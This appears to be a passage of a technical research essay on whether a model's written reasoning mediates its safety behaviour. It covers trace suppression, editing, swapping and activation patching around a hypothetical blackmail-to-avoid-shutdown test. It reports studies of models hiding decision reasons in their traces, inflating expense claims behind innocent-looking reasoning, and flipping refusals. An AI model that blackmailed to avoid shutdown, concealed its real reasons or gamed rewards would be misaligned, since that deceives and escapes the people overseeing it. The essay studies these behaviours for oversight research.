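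Some models can also write irrelevant text themselves, which may be more natural for them than a list of numbers. When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The question was about a historical nickname, so answering it probably took more recall than reasoning.

### Interpreting the result

If the benefit of rationales remains when the reasoning trace is suppressed, and the checks find no reasons in the replies, then the written reasoning was not necessary for the benefit. It may still affect decisions when it is present, since either the changed weights or the written reasoning may be enough to produce the benefit.

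If the benefit disappears, the reasons in the trace may have guided the decision, as per-decision mediation predicts. The model may instead have lost computation it needed to understand the scenario, or the unfamiliar format may have disrupted its behaviour.

On Lei and colleagues' yes/no questions, the models wrote almost no reasoning under the strict instruction and answered 83.9% correctly. With the forced opening, accuracy fell to 74.7%. Because the models were already writing almost no reasoning, the format probably caused this 9-point drop. On open-ended questions, where accuracy fell more, some of the drop came from the scoring, which counted only the first answer even if the model later corrected it.

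An experimenter can test for lost computation by suppressing the trace and asking both models simple questions about the scenario, such as who would be harmed if the affair became public. If they can't answer, they may have misbehaved because they didn't understand the situation. To test for a problem with format, the experimenter can suppress the trace in several ways. If an effect disappears with a forced opening but remains with the built-in switch, that is poor evidence that the trace mediates it.

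The models' blackmail rates matter as well as the gap between them. If both models blackmail in nearly every run with the reasoning trace suppressed, the gap will be close to zero whatever was learned from the rationales.

### When reasoning helps and when it does not

Studies that vary how much a model reasons have reached different conclusions about safety, partly because they test different things. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared models' responses to harmful requests with thinking on and off. With thinking on, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave no unsafe responses to one set of requests, even in adversarial tests designed to start it towards a harmful answer. With thinking off, 35.2% of its responses in those tests were unsafe.

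Without the adversarial start, however, the model was almost perfectly safe on the same requests with thinking off, so it evidently didn't need a trace to refuse ordinary harmful requests. Reasoning seems to have helped it recover from the adversarial start, but the result doesn't show that safety depends on the trace in general.

Three Qwen3 models showed the opposite pattern on another set of harmful requests that lacked the adversarial start. Qwen3-32B gave unsafe responses 21.9% of the time with thinking on and 7.0% with it off. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counted a response as unsafe if either the trace or the final answer was harmful. But judged on final answers alone, 13.3% of responses were unsafe with thinking on, still more than with it off. GLM-4.5-Air, tested in the same way, was safer with thinking on.

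A model can also identify a problem in its trace without correcting it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a conversation in which several sources disagreed about a number. In some versions, one source supported its claim with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for the sample size. Models often trusted this claim in the conversation even when they could identify the flaw by reviewing the claim alone.

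Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not reliably change its judgement after writing the right objection in its trace. In one case, it had to estimate a company's customer retention. Most sources put it at about 82%, but an analyst gave 49% with an implausibly narrow range. The model wrote in its trace that the range was suspicious, then gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%. In scenarios of this kind, it questioned the impossible statistic in 29% of its traces, and still endorsed the source in about half of those.

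Neither study compared models trained with and without rationales. Li and colleagues changed the mode but kept the weights fixed, so their results show when a trace helps a given model but not how training on rationales works.

### How much models can do without a trace

The stronger a model's latent reasoning, the less an experimenter can learn from suppression alone. Researchers measure this ability with a *no-trace time horizon*: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time without writing any reasoning. They fit a curve to the model's success rate,

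P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · log t))),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* is negative, because longer tasks are harder. The horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses 50%.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) measured 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of tasks. Without chain of thought, GPT-5.5 had a task-completion time horizon of about three minutes. Horizons doubled roughly once a year, and the trend pointed to about seven minutes by 2028.

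GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears to have passed that figure already. According to the system card, the UK AI Security Institute measured its horizon on maths problems at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that its estimate may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

A test on a wider range of tasks put Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, but this estimate depends on a questionable assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few hard tasks to fit the curve well. The fit to the short-answer tasks gave about two and a half hours, but was very uncertain. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. A reader objected that nothing in the data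 justified scores of zero, and that "somewhere north of 8 minutes" was a safer conclusion.

Astra's horizon also varied widely between tasks. On tasks where the curve fitted reasonably well, it ranged from 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in records of another AI's actions. At 80% reliability instead of 50%, its overall horizon was only about a minute and a half.

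*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) provides evidence that is easier to interpret. Subramani wrote new questions that require a chain of facts, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. To answer one of them, a model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. With no reported reasoning tokens, Astra was right every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. When the question referred to Belgrade only as the last capital city down the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol zero.

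Subramani suspects that Astra's design helps because it passes activations through some layers more than once, which would make such a model less dependent on written text to carry results back to earlier layers. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general ability.

These measurements matter for the blackmail test because the decision takes little reasoning. Ward and colleagues suggest that the amount of reasoning a person does in three minutes could be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test. If a model can do that much reasoning without a trace, any benefit of rationales that remains when the trace is suppressed could come from latent reasoning instead of a settled disposition.

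In a much weaker model, the same result would be clearer evidence of a settled disposition, although a low measured horizon can't rule out latent reasoning. Ward and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, partly because reasoning models aren't used to having to answer immediately. A horizon also measures only how much a model can work out silently on tasks with correct answers, not whether it does so when making moral choices.

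The benefit of rationales may disappear when the trace is removed because the model loses the computation the trace provided. This explanation is less likely, and the result somewhat more informative, if the model can understand the scenario and identify the relevant reasons without a trace. To test for this ability, an experimenter could show the model the emails and ask it to choose, in a single token, the strongest objection to blackmail from a list.

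## Editing the reasoning trace or swapping it between models

Suppressing a trace removes both its reasons and its computation. An experimenter can separate the two better by keeping the trace and changing its contents. The edit can range from deleting one sentence to replacing the whole trace with another model's.

### The first editing experiments

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) set the pattern for most later work. Its main model, which had 175 billion weights, wrote reasoning traces averaging four sentences before answering questions from eight multiple-choice sets.

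In the first test, the experimenters cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what remained. Averaged over the cutting points, the answer differed from the one given after the full trace 44% of the time for algebra problems and 2% of the time for easy school science questions.

In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to introduce a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one algebra problem, the mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model used the wrong figure, arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The sets of questions ranked in nearly the same order as in the first test.

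In the third test, a model that had not seen the question reworded the beginning of the trace, and the original model finished it. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit of the trace probably did not depend on information hidden in its exact wording. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning because the traces nearly always ended with an answer. If they had reworded the whole trace, it would still have contained that answer and the model would have repeated it, which is a problem with many later swaps.

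A trace can influence answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, cutting the trace changed answers more often than on any set except algebra, but writing a trace raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point. An experimenter also can't assume that a result from a small model holds for a large one. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-weight model did.

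Researchers have since refined these tests. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model a trace piece by piece and records the probability it assigns to each answer at every point. This can show the model moving towards an answer before its choice changes. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) paraphrases traces to look for hidden codes. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning but breaks the reasoning, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.

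### What counts as mediation

If editing a model's trace changes its answers, the model uses its trace. But the behaviour-only model may depend on its own trace just as much, so the experimenter has to make the same kind of edit to both models' traces and measure how the gap between the models changes. The table applies this to the blackmail test.

| Edit | Result that supports per-decision mediation | Another possible cause of that result |
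|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | The benefit of rationales grows as more of the trace is restored | The longer text allows more computation |
| Delete a step | Deleting an ethical reason raises misconduct more than deleting another sentence of similar length | The deletion leaves a gap that confuses the model |
| Insert an error | Weakening a reason, for example by adding that the executive has agreed to publication, makes the model act on the error | The model treats the error as a new fact about the scenario |
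| Paraphrase | The benefit survives rewording | The paraphrase still states the decision |
| Resample from a sentence onward | Misconduct is lower when the model continues from just after the reason than from just before it | The sentence announces a decision instead of giving a reason |
| Swap traces | The behaviour-only model behaves better after the rationale-trained model's trace, and the rationale-trained model behaves worse after the other's | The acting model copies the decision stated in the trace |

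Paraphrasing differs from the other edits because mediation predicts that behaviour will stay the same. If the reasons matter because of their meaning, a faithful rewording should work as well as the original. Unchanged behaviour supports mediation only if another edit does change behaviour, since a model that ignores its trace would also behave the same after a paraphrase.

An edit may have no effect because the model ignores the trace, because it notices an inserted error and corrects it, or because a deleted reason appears again later in the trace. The experimenter can rule out the last explanation by deleting every sentence that gives the reason.

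After any edit, the experimenter must also decide whether to make the model act immediately or let it continue reasoning. Making it act immediately measures what it can get from the edited text. Continued reasoning is closer to ordinary use, but it lets the model repair the trace, and the model may write the missing reasons itself.

### Deleting steps in frontier models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 leading models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. *Necessity* is the share of deletions that change the answer. They also gave each model only one sentence of its reasoning, and *sufficiency* is the share of these cases in which the model still reached its original answer. The table shows results for five of the models on classifying film reviews as positive or negative and on solving school maths problems.

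| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it looks. A review can only be positive or negative, so even a model that guessed after the edit should match its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched only 1.6% of the time. It probably often failed to give a usable answer to the edited text, which the scoring would have counted as a changed answer. OpenAI also doesn't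 release o4-mini's raw traces, so the deleted sentences presumably came from the explanation in its visible reply.

The low necessity figures are more believable, but they don't show that the reasoning was useless. If five sentences in a trace support the same answer, any one of them can be deleted without changing it. High sufficiency may also mean only that the model can answer from the question, which stays in the prompt. Deleting larger parts of the trace is a stronger test. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had little causal effect on answers to maths questions. Removing half the steps barely lowered performance.

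In another experiment, which is more relevant to ethical decisions, Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with either one cue or conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For three models whose reasoning had looked decorative, necessity was 3% to 18% with one cue and 28% to 35% with conflicting cues. The blackmail test also involves a conflict, because the assistant can protect its goal by acting unethically. Individual steps might therefore matter more there than in classifying a simple review, though nobody seems to have tested this by deleting the reasons a model learned from rationales.

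### Two studies of refusal

Refusing a harmful request is more like declining to blackmail someone than solving a maths problem is. Two studies of refusal seem to disagree about whether the reasoning trace matters.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) had four open models write five traces for each prompt and then five answers after each trace. They used 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, plus an additional 500 borderline ones for this test. A judge model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the outcome were fixed before the trace began, answers should vary as much after a single trace as they do across different traces.

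The scores varied much less among answers that shared a reasoning trace. For an 8-billion-weight version of Llama that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, their average standard deviation fell from 0.212 across all of a prompt's answers to 0.108 among answers with the same trace. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003.

Part of this fall comes simply from splitting the answers into small groups. If one answer in 25 differs from the rest purely by chance, the standard deviation is about 0.20 over all 25 answers but averages only 0.08 over the five groups of five, because four of the groups contain no variation. An experimenter could measure this part of the fall by shuffling a prompt's answers among its traces and repeating the calculation.

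Chance cannot explain the clearest cases. When asked to teach identity theft, the Llama model complied in all ten answers after each of two of its traces and refused in all ten after each of the other three. The network recalculates its activations from the text each time, so only the trace differed between these groups of answers.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026). They also tested four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, using harmful prompts designed to get past safety training and harmless prompts that looked suspicious. A probe read the activations at the first token of the trace and predicted whether the model would eventually refuse. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen answered one, was between 0.84 and 0.95. The first token's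 text predicted refusal poorly, so the information was in the activations.

They next cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, sampled eight final answers after each cut, and measured how much those answers disagreed:

disagreement = average of 4q(1 − q),

where *q* is the share of the eight answers that refuse. The measure is 0 when all the answers agree, and a coin flip would average 0.875. It was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace.

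Finally, they compared the models with thinking on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each condition. Thinking changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts. It made three models comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse both more often.

| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Ri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,446 harmful and borderline requests | 2,500 adversarial harmful requests and at least 2,885 harmless ones |
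| What they compared | Answers to one prompt after the same trace and after different traces | Outcomes across prompts, answers after a partial trace, and thinking on or off |
| Main result | Fixing the trace reduces variation | The outcome is largely predictable before the trace |

### How both results can hold

The probe and the sampling experiment measure different things. The probe can score well by detecting which prompts the model usually refuses. It can't distinguish a run where the model refuses a prompt from a run where it complies with the same prompt, because the probe reads activations from before the first sampled word, and these are identical on both runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured this variation between runs.

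An invented example shows how the results fit together. Suppose a model always refuses 35 of 100 prompts and always complies with another 35. For the other 30, the opening sentence of the trace determines whether the model refuses, and half of the openings lead to refusal. A probe that identified only which of the three groups a prompt belonged to would have an AUROC of about 0.96. The disagreement measure would be zero at 20% of the trace, because all the answers that followed a given opening would agree. The trace would still determine every outcome in the third group.

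Real openings can have this much influence. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the Llama model an opening in which it was trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft, its average compliance score was 0.98. When the opening noted that someone was asking the model how to commit identity theft, the score was 0.00. Each figure comes from 15 runs. The first 20% of a trace would normally include such a sentence, so low disagreement at that point may show that the early text has already determined the outcome.

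The disagreement measure also doesn't show whether a model's answer changes later in the trace, because it only compares answers that follow the same partial trace. If a model always refused when cut off at 20% of the trace but always complied after finishing it, the measure would be zero at both points.

Ri and colleagues also tested the effect of later text directly. Three judge models marked the sentences where a trace leaned towards refusing or complying. Between 15% and 34% of traces changed direction at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before each change and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect, and about three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a change had an effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested.

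This is good evidence that much of the apparent deliberation has no effect, but it doesn't show that none of the text matters. Ri and colleagues tested starting every trace with a five-word reminder to think about safety first. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, the reminder cut compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. Early text evidently had a large effect on the model, though it didn't improve its judgement about which requests were harmful.

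Models also differ in how early in the trace the outcome becomes fixed. Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled traces starting from successive sentences, using 32 prompts per model chosen because different traces led to different outcomes. The Llama model's outcome often became fixed after one sentence, while GPT-OSS-20B's became fixed gradually. They suggest that a model that learned by imitating traces may reproduce the form of deliberation without its function, although the two models also differ in size.

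Of these models, GPT-OSS-20B comes closest to being trained on rationales, because OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach it to reason over safety rules. When its trace was held fixed, its decision almost never varied. Neither study included a matching model trained without the reasons, so their results don't show how much of that training's benefit comes through the trace.

### Answers that depart from the trace

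Sometimes a model reaches one answer in its reasoning trace and then gives another. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models questions and then challenged the answers eight times, with expressions of doubt, appeals to experts or suggested wrong answers. Qwen3-32B first answered correctly when asked where in the throat a type of tissue is found. When the user asked whether it was sure, it worked through the options again in its trace and concluded that its answer had been right, but then gave a different one.

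The first time each correct answer turned wrong with thinking on, the trace still reached the correct conclusion in about 50% of cases on two sets of multiple-choice questions. With thinking off, the reasoning in the visible reply did so in only 13% to 15%. A second judge model agreed with this reading of the trace in 86 of 100 cases, found no clear conclusion in 13, and disagreed in one.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. But thinking also made the model change its answer less often, which accounts for most of the difference in percentages. The counts below are calculated from their figures for one of the two sets.

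| First change to a wrong answer | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning still correct | About 34 | About 23 |
| Reasoning wrong or unclear | About 33 | About 156 |
| Total | 67 | 179 |

Thinking prevented most of the cases in which both the reasoning and the answer failed, and only slightly increased the number in which just one of them failed. The pattern was the same on the other set of questions, with smaller numbers.

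The departures still matter for mediation, because the user's pressure affected the answer without passing through the trace's conclusion. A probe of the model's output suggests that this happened late, since the correct letter was still the most probable answer immediately after the trace in 84% of the cases where the model went on to answer incorrectly.

In the blackmail test, too, a model might write a sound argument against using the affair and then send the threatening email because its instructions stress its goal so heavily. An experimenter should therefore record how often each model's action matches the conclusion of its trace. If the rationale-trained model's actions match more often, training may have taught it to act on its reasons as well as to write them, and a mediation analysis would count that improvement as part of the direct effect or the interaction.

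### Traces that reinforcement learning leaves behind

A model can also keep writing a trace after training has made the trace unnecessary for its decisions. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a chat model with 7 billion weights to approve loans for Canadians and reject Americans. The model followed this rule for about 99.5% of new applicants. Its traces discussed income, employment and education, and never gave nationality as a reason.

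The experimenters then changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt but kept the original trace. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all would have reversed if the model had read the nationality directly from the prompt.

Most of nationality's influence therefore seemed to pass through the trace, even though the trace never cited it. The model described a small deficit as a minor concern when the applicant was Canadian, but was more likely to call the same finances precarious when an otherwise identical applicant was American.

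The result depended on how much of the trace the experimenters kept. When they kept the whole trace but let the model add to it, 75% of recommendations stayed the same. In one case, the model added a sentence about the applicant's relatively high income and changed a rejection to an approval. When they deleted the second half of the trace and let the model continue, about 37% stayed the same.

By contrast, *Vestigial reasoning in RL* reports that when Arditi suppressed the trace by forcing the same model to give a recommendation immediately, it still followed the nationality rule in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. The post's explanation is that the trace is vestigial, meaning that it persists although the decision no longer depends on it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever text accompanied a reward, whether or not the text helped earn it. Once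 the model can apply the rule in a single pass, nothing in training pushes it to stop writing the trace.

Both results can be true of the same model, because it takes the conclusion from the trace when there is one and can usually get the answer from the prompt when there isn't. In the four-cell comparison of models and traces, this is the case where either source is enough. It is therefore more accurate to call the loan model's trace *unnecessary* than to say it has no causal role.

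In another reader's experiment, the trace came closer to having no role at all. The reader rewarded a model for claiming more money in expenses and penalised it for openly planning to lie. The model learned to inflate its claims after an innocent-looking trace, and it kept inflating them when the reader deleted the trace or replaced it with noise.

Readers of the loan study also questioned whether the mediation would last. One argued that the model used its trace as a convenient place to store a decision it had already made, and that more training, or training with swapped traces, would teach it to ignore the trace and read the nationality directly. If so, the amount of mediation in a rationale-trained model may depend on when training stopped. An experimenter could test this by repeating the swaps on copies of the model saved at several points during training.

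### What a borrowed trace carries

Studies that pass traces between models show that a swap can easily succeed for the wrong reason. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models the traces of three stronger ones. With complete traces, the weaker models came on average within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models' accuracy on AIME, a maths competition. On their own, they solved only 16% to 46% of the problems.

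They then revealed each trace in ten stages. The weaker model had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue the reasoning first in the other. The table shows how often the weaker model's first correct answer came before the trace had stated the full answer. It covers problems that the stronger model solved and the weaker one eventually got right.

| Questions | Had to answer immediately | Could continue reasoning |
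|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 40.1% | 77.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 64.4% | Not reported |

On the maths problems, a model that had to answer immediately mostly copied an answer already in the text. But on the exam questions, the weaker models could often answer correctly without copying. The logic puzzles have answers in several parts, and models that had to answer immediately first succeeded when about 83% of those parts had appeared in the text.

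A model that could continue a partial trace often used it, but it might have solved some of these problems without help. A fair comparison also needs the model's success rate without any of the trace.

In the blackmail test, the behaviour-only model might likewise comply with the shutdown only because the borrowed trace ends with a promise to comply.

How well a trace transfers also depends on how the two models are related. *CoT-X* (2025) tested 64 pairs of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models on Japanese medical licensing questions. Traces transferred most reliably within a model family, but they still helped across families after a program had compressed them into a more uniform form. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that openings from the Llama model had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model that had learned from the same teacher. A trace may fail to transfer between unrelated models because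 of its style rather than its reasons.

A behaviour-only model and a rationale-trained model built from the same starting model avoid most of this problem, but fine-tuning can still give them different styles. The experimenter can measure how unexpected a borrowed trace is to the acting model:

surprise = − (1/n) · Σ_t log p_a(r_t | x, r_1, …, r_(t−1)),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the trace, r_t is the token at position *t*, *x* is the scenario and p_a is the acting model's probability. A borrowed trace will usually score higher than the model's own. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because the ethical reasons may be exactly what the behaviour-only model would not have written.

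The acting model might also notice that it didn't write the text, and become suspicious or conclude that it is being tested. There is little published evidence on how often this happens. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite work in which models mistook planted reasoning for their own and continued it, which suggests that a swap can go unnoticed. If the model may continue its trace after the swap, a judge can search the added text for remarks about inserted or unfamiliar reasoning, but this check isn't possible if the model is forced to act immediately.

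### Controls for a swap

The simplest control is a *self-swap*, in which the experimenter reinserts a model's own saved trace using the same procedure that inserts the other model's trace. The rate of misconduct should stay the same. If it changes, the insertion itself is changing the model's behavior, perhaps because the marker at the end of the trace is misplaced.

To control for style, a third model rewords both models' traces in the same neutral style, without seeing the scenario. It should produce several versions of each trace, because the identity-theft openings show that a small change in wording can reverse a decision.

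To control for copied decisions, the experimenter removes every sentence that states or clearly implies what the model will do. The cut must be the same in both models' traces, and a judge should confirm that a reader can no longer tell which action will follow. The next table adds these controls to the invented blackmail example. In every row, the behaviour-only model acts without any further reasoning.

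| Trace before the action | Behaviour-only model's own | Rationale-trained model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved and reinserted | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Paraphrased | 38% | 27% | 11 points |
| Paraphrased, decision removed | 39% | 33% | 6 points |

The self-swap gives 40%, the model's usual rate, so inserting a trace does not by itself change the rate. Rewording both traces in one style reduces the difference from 15 points to 11, so about 4 points depend on wording. Removing the stated decisions reduces it by another 5. The remaining 6 points come from the rest of the content, including the ethical reasons.

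Those 6 points may understate the effect of the reasons. In ordinary use, an argument can produce a decision in the trace, which then produces the action, so removing the decision removes one way the argument affects the action. The experimenter can add a version in which the behaviour-only model reads the argument without its conclusion and writes its own. If the model now concludes that it should comply with the shutdown, the argument has changed its decision without supplying a conclusion to copy.

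Experimenters also need to run the same controls with the rationale-trained model choosing the actions, because a trace may affect only a model that has learned to follow it. Each scenario also needs many traces. GPT-OSS-20B gave almost identical answers when it was given the same trace, so a hundred answers from one trace would be little more informative than a single answer. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to sample more traces and take only one or two actions after each.

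## Intervening on activations and on the weight change

Suppressing, editing or swapping a trace changes only the text a model reads, so these experiments can't reveal latent reasoning or show which internal computations use the reasons. To study either, an experimenter has to change the activations or weights directly, which requires an open model or the developer's cooperation.

### How activation patching works

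*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another and measures how the output changes. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the standard form, with a clean run where the model answers correctly and a corrupted run where an altered input makes it fail. The blackmail test might use the following steps, with invented numbers.

1. *Clean run.* The model reads the emails and a trace full of ethical reasons. The experimenter saves its activations and records a 90% probability that it complies with the shutdown.
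2. *Altered run.* The model reads the same emails, but a factual summary of the same length replaces the trace. The probability falls to 60%.
3. *Patched run.* The experimenter repeats the altered run. At one layer, and only at the positions of the trace, the saved activations from the clean run overwrite the new ones. The later layers then compute their results from this mixture.
4. *Measurement.* The probability rises to 84%, so the patch has restored 24 of the 30 lost points.

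Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of where the trace has its effect.

Copying activations from the clean run into the altered run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether they are *necessary*. The two tests can disagree because a network may have a second way of producing the same behaviour. Two simple controls are to copy a run's activations into an identical run, which should change nothing, and to copy activations at the same number of random positions, which should change little.

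### Patching the positions of the trace

In February 2026, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore turned this method into a score, the chain-of-thought (CoT) Mediation Index. They ran each model on a question with reasoning text and again without it. They then copied activations from the run without reasoning into the reasoning-text positions of the other run, one layer at a time, and recorded how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell.

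Any patch can disturb a network, so they also patched an equal number of random positions outside the trace and averaged several draws. If D_trace is the fall from patching the trace and D_control is the average fall from patching elsewhere, the score for a layer is

index = max(0, D_trace − D_control) / (D_trace + D_control).

Each fall counts as zero if the patch raises the probability. To keep tiny numbers from producing large scores, the index is zero if the two falls add up to less than 0.0001, and the denominator is never smaller than 0.001.

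Suppose the log-probability of the answer is −2.0 (a probability of about 13.5%). Patching the trace lowers it to −2.9 (5.5%), and patching random positions lowers it to −2.3 (10%). The drops are 0.9 and 0.3, so the index is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5.

Falls of 0.009 and 0.003 would also give an index of 0.5, although neither would noticeably change what the model does. The index measures how specific the effect is to the trace, not its size, so experimenters should report the falls as well.

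The table gives averages over all layers for the first 20 questions of StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. It leaves out phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, for which the paper prints identical figures in every column, probably by mistake.

| Model | Average index | Average share of layers with a score above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
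| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 5.14% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 1.94% |
| phi-1_5 | 0.0092 | 1.25% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored about 13 times as high as phi-4, a model nearly four times its size. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute the gap to the smaller model's training in reasoning. That is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, and the comparison uses only 20 questions.

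They also warn that a score near zero does not prove that a model made no use of the trace. Attention can move information from the trace to other positions in an early layer. Patching the trace positions in later layers then has no effect, because the other positions already hold the information. Averaging over all layers is especially likely to hide the trace's influence, since a model that takes information from the trace in only two of 40 layers will score close to zero even if it depends heavily on that information.

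A further problem is that the models did not write the reasoning text. For StrategyQA, it consisted of facts and intermediate questions supplied with the dataset, followed by the cue "Let's think step by step". For ten questions about common misconceptions, it consisted of the cue alone. Nearly all the scores on those questions were zero, which Sathyanarayanan and colleagues interpret as a near-total bypass of the chain of thought, but the text contained almost no reasoning for the models to use. On 20 school maths problems with full worked solutions, DialoGPT-large scored between 0 and 0.87 on individual problems, with five at zero. It had scored 0.0137 on StrategyQA, so the score seems to depend at least as much on the task and the text as on the model.

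An experimenter can give the rationale-trained and behaviour-only models the same trace and patch the activations one sentence at a time. The comparison run should contain neutral text of equal length in place of the trace, because a prompt without it has no activations to copy at many of the positions. If patching the ethical sentences changes the rationale-trained model's decision more than the behaviour-only model's, training has probably taught it to use those reasons.

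The reverse experiment copies activations from a run with a reasoning trace into a run without one. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) does this for attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. For each token of the trace in turn, it copies a head's output into the run without a trace, at the point where the model is about to answer. Patching one token position took about 30 seconds on a single graphics processor, so a trace of 1,000 tokens would take more than eight hours. This running time helps to explain why such studies use small models and few questions.

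### Switching off the weight change for part of the computation

The counterpart for weight-level shaping is to remove or scale what training did to the weights. If W_0 stands for the behaviour-only model's weights and W_1 for the rationale-trained model's, an experimenter can build models between them:

W(α) = W_0 + α · (W_1 − W_0).

Scaling the weight change by α gives the behaviour-only model at α = 0, the rationale-trained model at α = 1, and a model with half the change at α = 0.5. Many experimenters fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and stores the change in small separate matrices, so they can easily switch the change off.

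Scaling the whole weight change affects both the trace a model writes and how it acts on the trace, so it can't separate the two routes unless the experimenter also holds the trace fixed. Removing the change completely only gives back the comparison model. An experimenter can learn more by keeping the change for one part of the computation and removing it for the rest. A trace swap is a coarse version of this, since one set of weights generates the trace and another selects the action.

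*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) separates fine-tuning's effect on how a model processes the prompt from its effect on how the model generates the reply. As a model processes text, each attention layer stores numbers called keys and values for every token. In a standard Transformer, this store, the KV cache, is the only route by which earlier tokens can affect later ones. Loos and Eberle had a fine-tuned model process the prompt and its starting model generate the reply from the fine-tuned model's cache. They then reversed the roles.

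They fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 12 tasks and tested them with reasoning turned off. Some tasks taught conventions, such as always answering in German. Others taught dispositions, such as flattering users or the broad misalignment that follows from training on bad medical advice. The rest taught abilities, such as extracting data into a fixed format. The table sorts the results by the two questions patching can answer.

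| | Fine-tuned model needs its own cache | Fine-tuned model can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Its cache is enough to change the starting model | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, flattery; step-by-step answers in the Qwen models | Step-by-step answers in Llama |
| Its cache is not enough | Misalignment in the Qwen models, when the patch left out the last token of the prompt | Data extraction, sentence parsing, pronunciation |

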